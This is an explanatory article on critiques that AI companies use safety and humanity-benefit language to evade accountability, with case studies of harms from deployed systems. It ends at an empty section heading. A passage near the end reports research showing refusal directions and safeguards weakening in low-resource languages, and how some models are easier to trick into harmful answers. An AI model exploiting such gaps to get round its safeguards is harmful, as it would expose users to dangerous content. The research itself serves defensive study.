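# Critiques of AI safety and benefit-to-humanity rhetoric as a means of evading accountability

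## What accountability means and how the charge arose

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) commonly say that they do so safely and for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to benefit all of humanity, and its rival Anthropic presents itself as devoted to safety. Critics argue that this language helps these companies escape accountability for harms they are already causing. They say the harms fall mainly on marginalised groups, meaning people with less power, wealth or legal protection than others, for example because of race, sex, disability, poverty or country.

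The best-known version of the charge comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher. They criticise the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. On DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces their 2024 paper of that name, they write that this movement produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, "while using the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". Testing this claim requires a definition of accountability, since people often use the word mainly as praise.

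### Accountability as a relation

Most researchers on AI accountability start from a definition that Mark Bovens developed for government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He wanted a way to establish whether European Union institutions answered to anyone. He complained that "accountability" had become an icon of good governance, useful for conveying trustworthiness or keeping critics at a distance, and he defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it has done, the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or even a single journalist.

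Several practices that look like accountability fail this definition. Publishing information fails because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it, and consulting interested groups before a decision fails because it involves no judgement on conduct. Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to offer whatever account it likes. He allows that this obligation can be self-imposed, as in voluntary audits. That leaves a grey area that is important for AI companies, which wrote many of their safety commitments themselves. For sanctions, the possibility of consequences is enough, and these can be as informal as bad publicity.

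*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, and Gebru and Torres's charge concerns the mechanism. A company whose managers publish their principles and apologise for mistakes may have the virtue, but it is subject to the mechanism only if an outside body can question those managers and impose consequences based on their answers.

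Bovens's definition needs adapting before it can be moved from public bodies to private companies. A minister answers to a parliament that delegated power to the minister, but the public has not delegated power to AI developers in a comparable way. The definition also has no separate place for the people who were hurt. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that those harmed by someone's faulty action, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, want a three-way relation between developer, regulator and public. They expect a regulator that deals only with developers to drift towards the developers' priorities, so they want the public to be able to challenge the regulator too, chiefly through the courts.

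Put together, these works yield a test with five steps:

1. Someone identifies a responsible actor. Bovens calls the usual obstacle the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. The simplest way round it is to hold the whole organisation responsible.

2. Someone identifies the people harmed. Without this step a company can answer fully to its investors, say, while the people it injured have no standing at all.

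3. Information about the conduct is available. Metcalf and colleagues point out that developers do most of the documenting themselves and so choose what to record. Because a court can hold a company liable for dangers it knew about, the company also has a reason not to find out.

4. A forum can question the actor and judge the answers.

5. Consequences or remedies follow. Bovens would settle for the possibility of consequences, but for an injured person a remedy is much of the point.

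Metcalf and colleagues discuss a case that shows how the steps work and what their limits are. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. In 2021, with the support of the American Civil Liberties Union, he sued for compensation and for changes to how the police use facial recognition. The case had an identifiable actor, an identifiable victim and a court with the power to order a remedy. But Williams could sue only because he had personally been injured. If the deeper fault lies in racially biased training data, American law gives the affected group no way to have that data rejected.

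Language could interfere with accountability at any of the five steps. A company that says its work benefits all of humanity may fail to mention who loses, and one that describes its model as an agent may draw blame away from itself. A voluntary safety report can take the place of a forum with the power to hold the company to account. Evidence is needed to establish whether any of this happens in practice.

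In Bovens's account, actors answer for their conduct after the fact, although the expectation of having to answer shapes what they do beforehand. A court can examine a wrongful arrest this way, but human extinction would leave nobody to hold a hearing. Accountability for that kind of risk therefore has to attach to present conduct, such as what a company tested for and what it released despite the results.

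### Intent and effect

Read strictly, Gebru and Torres's phrase "to evade" means that companies talk about safety and humanity in order to escape accountability. A weaker reading is that such talk reduces accountability, whatever the speakers intend.

The difference between intent and effect is an old one in writing about computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Helen Nissenbaum, return to her 1996 article, in which she worried that nobody in a computerised society would step forward to take the blame for harm, "whether due to genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance". The two may look identical to the injured person, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prove a charge. A critic who alleges intent needs evidence of what the speakers knew and wanted, such as internal documents, testimony, or a pattern in which safety talk increases when a regulator comes near and fades afterwards.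 A critic who alleges an effect needs a comparison showing that some court, regulator or newspaper did less than it would otherwise have done. The claim about effect can be true even if the speakers were sincere, and bad faith does not prove it, since a company might try to fend off a regulator with talk of humanity and fail.

Gebru sometimes makes the stronger claim that the evasion is intentional. Speaking to Time about the poorly paid workers on whom AI systems depend, she said that the image of a sentient machine with no humans involved was part of a "concerted effort to hide what's going on". Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar whose essay DAIR recommends on the same page as the "evade accountability" sentence, thinks that those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it both sincerely care about the good of humanity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute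 where he is a faculty associate. But he believes that their quarrel crowds out more important questions about whom AI systems include and exclude. His position shows that a critic can accept the claim about effect while rejecting the claim about intent.

Neither claim settles how dangerous future AI will be, because a company can exploit a real danger and can also sincerely fear one that doesn't exist.

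### Two research communities

The argument grew out of a division between researchers. People in AI ethics study harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. People in AI safety, in the narrow sense, try to prevent advanced systems from escaping control, pursuing goals their makers did not intend, or giving dangerous help to people who mean harm. Many of them worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas fairly call the two "overlapping communities", because some work, such as a method for finding out what a model has learned, may serve both.

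In its wide sense, though, "safety" means preventing any serious harm, and this double meaning damages the debate. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed that everyone claims to support AI safety but means different things by it. This makes accountability harder, because a company may promise the public safety in the wide sense and then report on it in the narrow one. For example, tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons do not show whether it treats job applicants fairly.

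### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the 2024 charge

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. With the linguist Emily M. Bender and others, they wrote a paper on large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. The phrase "stochastic parrots" in its title reflects the view that such a model strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that large models are expensive, harm the environment and tend to promote racism.

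Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions and said she would discuss a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google then told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's bar for publication. Gebru says on her social media profile that Google fired her for writing about the dangers of language models and for raising awareness of discrimination at work. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security rules. The paper appeared at an academic conference the following month.

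Critics came to treat this as the founding example of a company silencing people who study its harms. It bears on the information step because, whichever account of the exit is right, Google decided whether its employees could put their names to a paper criticising its own technology. But it is limited evidence for the later charge. Google defended itself by citing research standards and the terms of a resignation, and didn't mention saving humanity. If Google meant to suppress the paper, it also failed badly, because the dispute helped make the paper famous.

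Warnings of catastrophe became part of the dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the signers, who eventually numbered more than 30,000. Parts of the letter demanded accountability. In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signers asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation and insisted that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They also cited OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important at some point, and replied that this point had come.

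They cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, which displeased its authors. Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities and a story about AI that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said.

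Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published their full reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise machine-made media, and with its line about unelected tech leaders. But they objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, which they said included the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. They added that talk of "powerful digital minds" misplaces agency, and wrote that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

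This programme covers the five steps fairly completely. The responsible actors are the companies that build and deploy the systems. The authors want the people affected to have a say, including immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs, and artists whose work companies have taken. They also want a legal duty to document and disclose training data and model designs. They are vaguer about the forum and the penalties, calling for regulation without describing a regulator.

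They were also answering a nonprofit and its signers, many of whom had no AI product to sell. Bengio was a university professor asking companies to stop. A company could not easily have used his signature to escape accountability, although an outsider's warning may still draw attention away from present harms. The target became clearer two months later, in May 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Both companies continued to build the kind of systems their leaders had warned about.

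Gebru and Torres published their paper the following year. They devote most of it to arguing that the drive for AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics through a group of seven movements they call TESCREAL. Whether that genealogy is right does not settle whether the sentence about evading accountability is true. Another of their arguments bears more directly on accountability. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they deny that anyone can build a safe system whose applications are undefined. A forum needs a standard to judge by, and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding the developers of language-model applications to account, makes standards one of its five required elements. Engineers can test a bridge against the load it has to carry, but it is much harder to say what would count as failure for a system intended to do everything.

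### Positions in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had spread beyond the research community. NPR's guide *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) described a range of competing voices and ideologies in a debate that many people saw as having two sides. NPR illustrated it with portraits of people as far apart as Gebru, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the populist strategist Steve Bannon.

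Gebru's own view had hardened. In a November interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she told the journalist Gil Duran that the warnings are code for the claim that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked this rhetoric to the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing and to the defence contracts they wanted, but then said the companies were also using it as an excuse not to list. An account of motive that fits both outcomes is hard to test. She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and being told that only AI could kill every human. She suggested that billionaires dwell on such things because they are too privileged to imagine anything else threatening them. This explanation treats the fear as sincere, so it fits poorly with the idea that the warnings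 are a sales pitch.

By then, company leaders who warn of catastrophe were asking for rules or something like them. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), in July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, and Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models before release under federal oversight. Its reviews would start as voluntary and might become binding. These requests weaken the simple claim that companies intend to evade accountability, since a company trying to avoid every forum would be unlikely to propose one. They do not refute it, because Metcalf and colleagues expect a forum that the industry funds and helps design to drift.

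The events of September were stronger evidence against the idea that apocalyptic talk is marketing, because the labs that supposedly benefit from such talk feared its effects. Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity this decade, and a post by an employee of four months drew 142 million views. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) then reported panic inside the labs, where people feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections.

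Independent researchers worried about extinction want AI companies stopped, and several of them regard the companies' own safety talk as inadequate. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told NPR in a report carried by KPBS (2025) that time was running out to prevent a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Accusing such people of shielding an industry they want to halt makes little sense, though their movement has ties to that industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on making existential risk respectable, and that the people trained with that money went to work in AI laboratories as well as in universities, think tanks and government.

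On 14 September President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, though by early November he was saying he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. A year earlier, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which regulation serves the industry it should restrain. Amodei rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

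Sacks and Gebru agree that a company can benefit from talking about danger, but they disagree about what it gains. Sacks says Anthropic gains regulation that suits it, while Gebru says companies avoid answering for harms already done. Gebru and her co-authors want regulation that forces companies to disclose how they build their systems. Washington's rivalry with China gave it a strong motive to resist such rules. The Internet Governance Project (2026) says this rivalry produced a competing story about AI, in which safety rules imposed in advance are obstacles. It adds that many of the most powerful people in AI policy want to believe both that story and the story of catastrophe.

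## Harms to marginalised groups from deployed AI systems

The charge that AI companies evade accountability assumes that they have done something they should account for. Evidence that their systems harm people with little power ranges from lawsuits over individual arrests to laboratory tests in which researchers change only a name, a dialect or a language and compare the answers. These tests can show that a model treats people differently, but not that it has hurt anyone.

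### A health algorithm that mistook spending for illness

The best-documented case is older than ChatGPT. American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders rarely get to see inside commercial software, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the quantity it was built to predict. The harm arose as follows:

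1. The software takes a patient's insurance claims for the past year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. It leaves out race.

2. From these it predicts how much the patient's care will cost in the coming year, and that prediction serves as the risk score.

3. The hospital automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it asks their doctors to consider enrolling them.

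4. Sicker people usually cost more, so the score looks like a measure of illness. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and distrust and discrimination also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

5. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

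The software was close to fair as a forecast of costs, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Its accuracy about costs produced the bias against Black patients. Obermeyer told the Washington Post that the algorithm was "letting healthier white patients cut in line ahead of sicker black patients" (quoted in KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals*, 2019).

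The study's most quoted figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin are equally ill. No real predictor has that much information about its patients. When the researchers trained new algorithms, the top group was 14.1% Black if the algorithm predicted costs and 26.7% Black if it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share but left it well below 46.5%.

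Doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly didn't. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%. This is evidence against relying on a human in the loop, although it doesn't show whom doctors would have chosen without the software.

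The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and worked with the researchers to fix the mistake. Their new target, which combined health with cost, cut the measured bias by 84%. Checking for this kind of error now takes little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified the biased cost target using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

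### Who answered for the health algorithm

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to stop using Impact Pro, software made by its subsidiary Optum, unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, their letter called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

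The case does well at the start of the five-step test because the responsible company could be identified, although it tried to share the responsibility. In a statement reported in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth welcomed the finding that its model predicted cost well, but said that the score was only one element in choosing patients and that the doctor's knowledge was the most important. An industry analyst likewise asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. Both responses raise the problem of many hands. The enrolment figures partly answer it, since doctors' judgement had made so little difference to who was enrolled.

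The people harmed were harder to find, because the study identified them only as a group and a patient whom the software passed over had no way of knowing it. Information about the company's conduct came from academics with rare access, and regulators used their legal power to demand an explanation only after reading that work. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* put the possible fine at up to $1,000 per violation. But a fine goes to the state and a corrected algorithm helps future patients, so neither is a remedy for someone who missed years of care.

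UnitedHealth defended itself by citing predictive accuracy and the role of doctors, and nobody involved spoke of saving humanity. The case therefore shows serious harm and weak accountability without the language that Gebru and Torres blame. It is also poor evidence of bad faith, because Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the developers were explicitly worried about bias and still failed to see that their choice of prediction target concealed it.

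### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Gebru is known partly for *Gender Shades* (2018), in which she and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

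Publicity prompted the three companies named in the first study to improve. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first study had left out, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Researchers and the press acted as a forum here, though they had no legal power.

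Police use face recognition to compare a suspect's face with a database of photographs. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference. Better software does not help if officers treat a possible match as proof. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans, most of them Black, after a face recognition match, often without checking basic evidence such as an alibi. Police seldom disclose that they used the technology, so nobody knows the true number of wrongful arrests or can calculate an error rate.

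Robert Williams, who sued Detroit in 2021, got further than any patient in the Optum case. The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result. It also agreed to review earlier cases in which officers had used the technology to get a warrant. All five steps were in place, and the police department had to answer to a federal court. However, the company that supplied the software was not a defendant and did not have to explain anything.

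### Language models in hiring and medicine

Tests of hiring bias usually give a model the same CV under different names. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 361,000 invented CVs and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men and Black men lower than everyone else. The paper estimated that these differences could shift a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

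Human recruiters are not obviously better. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The two figures measure different outcomes but are similar in size. The direction of the models' bias is less stable. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic detail, such as a company's description of its culture, made models favour Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. A company could therefore pass a simple fairness test and still discriminate in practice, against a group the test's designers did not expect. One model can also serve thousands of employers,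 so an applicant can face the same small bias at many firms.

The medical evidence points to excessive treatment as well as neglect. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, changing only the description of the patient, and collected 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or gay. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender patients six or seven times as often as doctors thought justified. They also recommended more scans for patients described as rich. The answers did not affect anyone's care. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both the hiring and the medical tests,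 so the figures do not describe current products.

### Safety measures that do harm

Some of the harm comes from attempts to make models safe. Companies use toxicity filters, which score text for offensiveness, to moderate posts and clean up training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) showed that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Filters meant to protect readers from abuse can therefore silence people who are often targets of it. The models had learned this bias from the people who labelled the data. Labellers marked fewer of the tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that training a model to avoid toxic text made it worse at handling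 African American English.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues found a subtler problem. They gave models, including GPT-4, passages in African American English and standard American English and asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they sentenced these speakers to death 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for speakers of standard English. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly positive descriptions. Companies train models on human ratings partly to remove offensive content, and here that training had removed the open racism but not the prejudice against the dialect.

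Hidden bias weakens accountability because an auditor who asks a model directly about a group gets a reassuring answer. Bias is not always hidden, however. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found that naming someone as a dialect speaker produced stronger bias than their use of the dialect did, so open prejudice had survived safety training in that case. Safety researchers seldom look for either hidden or open bias. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

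### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its broad definition of "sexualised" included images of people in swimwear, so the images counted varied widely in severity.

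The victims in this case could see the pictures and knew which company's system had made them, so finding out who was harmed did not require a statistical study. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying customers and then, within days of Ofcom's announcement, said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. That change did not help the women whose pictures were already circulating, and its speed suggests that the company could have made it before release.

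### Weaker performance and safeguards outside English

Gebru traces much of the bias in language models to the internet text companies train them on. She told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that this text "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. The training text is also largely in English, as are the tests companies use to check their safeguards. According to *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), every public safety dataset in an earlier review included English, and only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese.

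Chandran (2026), in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, an article for the news site Rest of World, contrasted this problem with OpenAI's decision to pause training on a model over safety concerns. She cited a machine translation error involving Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* compared such failures to Facebook's record in Myanmar. Facebook's staff had received at least fifteen warnings, and according to Amnesty International, the company's algorithms intensified hatred of the Rohingya minority before the army's atrocities of 2017.

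*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate on 1,000 medical sentences, half translated into Tigrinya and half into Amharic. Native speakers rated the clinical risk of each translation, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their ratings. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide". It also dropped the "non" from an instruction to put no weight on a limb, left the drug's name out of a prescription for amoxicillin, and turned advice to "wean down" a medicine into advice to cut off breasts. In sentences of the kind that doctors give to patients, more than 17% of the mistranslations carried a high clinical risk.

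That percentage comes from sentences chosen to produce a wide range of errors, so it is not an error rate for ordinary use. The researchers picked sentences dense with medical terms and deliberately included many that came back garbled when translated back into English. They also did not follow any patients. But simple remedies, such as rephrasing the English first or translating through a related language, did not make a poor translation system safe.

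Reports of actual harm come mostly from people who work with those affected. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* says that asylum seekers who cannot get a human translator run their documents through machine translation, and that officials often refuse their applications because of "inconsistencies" the software introduced. The organisation sees these cases in its daily work, but it gives no count and provides the human translation it recommends. If the organisation is right, the applicant alone suffers the consequences of an error that neither the official nor the software company has any reason to look for.

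The newest large models have closed much of the gap between languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, with doctors correcting every translation. On the multiple-choice and reasoning tasks, the models scored on average 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. But the five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages. They averaged between 79% and 84% in those three languages, while no open or specialised medical model averaged more than 60%. On questions requiring written answers, GPT-5.4 did as well in those three languages as in the other six.

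The harm now depends heavily on which model people use. Clinics that cannot pay for the best systems, or cannot send patients' data abroad, may have to rely on the free models that do worst in African languages. Buying a medical model would not solve the problem, because the three medical models lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points.

Safeguards against harmful requests show a similar weakness in small open models. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They started from earlier evidence that a model's refusals depend on a particular direction in its internal activity. To find it, they took the model's average internal state on harmful English prompts and subtracted the average on harmless ones, which gives a vector *r*<sub>en</sub>. They did the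 same in each African language to get *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>, and calculated how much of the English signal survived:

retained share = (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>) × 100%

A result of 100% would mean the full English signal was present, and 0% would mean none of it was. The result was below 10% for nearly every pair of model and language, and negative for several. The exception was Swahili in Meta's Llama, at about 27%. These results show that English safety training has barely carried over inside the models. They don't show how often a Hausa speaker would get a dangerous reply, because the models' answers were not what was measured.

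Tests of actual answers from larger commercial models give more mixed results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages. Twenty-two of the configurations were easier to trick into harmful answers in English than in languages with little training data. Safeguards therefore do not always weaken outside English, but they remained weak for particular combinations of language and request, especially requests about theft and weapons, and an average score would hide these weaknesses.

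These tests mostly concern dangerous instructions, and a model can refuse all of those and still insult the person using it. The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges the problem. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites an exercise run by Singapore's media regulator in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to draw stereotypes out of language models in regional languages, and succeeded more than 1,000 times. Because the participants were trying to get such replies, the count is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet them, but the citation shows that the companies know where to look for them.

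## Costs borne by data workers and people near data centres

Building and running a large model also harms people who may never use it. Much of the work of sorting training data and grading the model's answers goes to low-paid people in poorer countries. Developers need enormous amounts of electricity, and people who live beside a power plant breathe its exhaust.

### Data work and subcontracting

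Data workers do several jobs. A labeller assigns each item a category, such as marking a passage as hate speech, so that software can learn to recognise that category. A content moderator decides whether a post on a social network should stay up, and developers can also use those decisions as training data. A rater compares two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict what raters would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until that model scores its answers highly.

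Developers rarely employ data workers directly. According to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*, these workers get the work through online platforms or outsourcing companies. The outsourcing companies compete for contracts and, as Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) explains, risk losing them if they don't deliver a lot of work quickly. The developer therefore influences the pace and budget, but the worker has a contract only with the outsourcing company.

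Data workers may be in a different country from the subcontractors that hire them. The African Content Moderators Union and the nonprofit Personaldata.io traced data from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and from there to clients such as Meta and OpenAI. One of the researchers said that subcontractors can profit from hiring where governments enforce workers' rights less strictly, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive*.

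### The Kenyan workers who made ChatGPT safer

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was hard to sell because it sometimes produced violent, sexist and racist text. OpenAI decided to build a detector to block such text before it reached the user. The detector needed labelled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail.

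Perrigo (2023) based the Time article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people did the labelling. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. All four said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child.

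Sama disputed much of this. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The workers described counselling as rare and unhelpful, and Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Sama also said workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but wouldn't say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It said the $12.50 had to cover offices, supervisors and other costs.

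Companies often defend such wages by comparing them with local pay. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour. Sama's lowest-paid labellers earned 13% less than that, though the comparison is a little unfair to Sama because the labellers' figure is after tax. Their pay was therefore ordinary or slightly low for a local desk job, but the work was far worse than a receptionist's.

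OpenAI could have afforded higher pay for the workers. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. An extra $2 an hour for the workers would have at least doubled their take-home pay and cost about $32,000 before tax. A year later, OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

This was a useful safety measure in the ordinary sense, since a chatbot that describes child abuse to its users does harm. But it protected users by having a few dozen poorly paid people read the material first. A company that counts only the drop in its model's harmful answers would record this purely as an improvement.

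Asked about the Kenyan workers, an OpenAI spokesperson answered Perrigo in the kind of language that Gebru and Torres complain about: "Our mission is to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." The spokesperson also called the labelling a necessary step towards limiting harmful content. This is weak evidence of evasion, because OpenAI also confirmed what the workers had done and the story appeared regardless. OpenAI's more effective defence was its contract with Sama. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

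In February 2022 Sama began a project, separate from the labelling, to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which its billing document classified as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication and that it had not opened them. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Its managers told staff that they were reacting to an earlier Time investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost the $70 monthly bonus they had received on top of a basic salary of $170. Others lost their jobs. One labeller said they had told managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

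If the Time investigation prompted the cancellation, publicity worked as the kind of informal sanction that Bovens allows for. But the cancellation left the labellers worse paid or out of work, even though low pay was one of the problems Time had exposed.

### Lawsuits and organising since 2022

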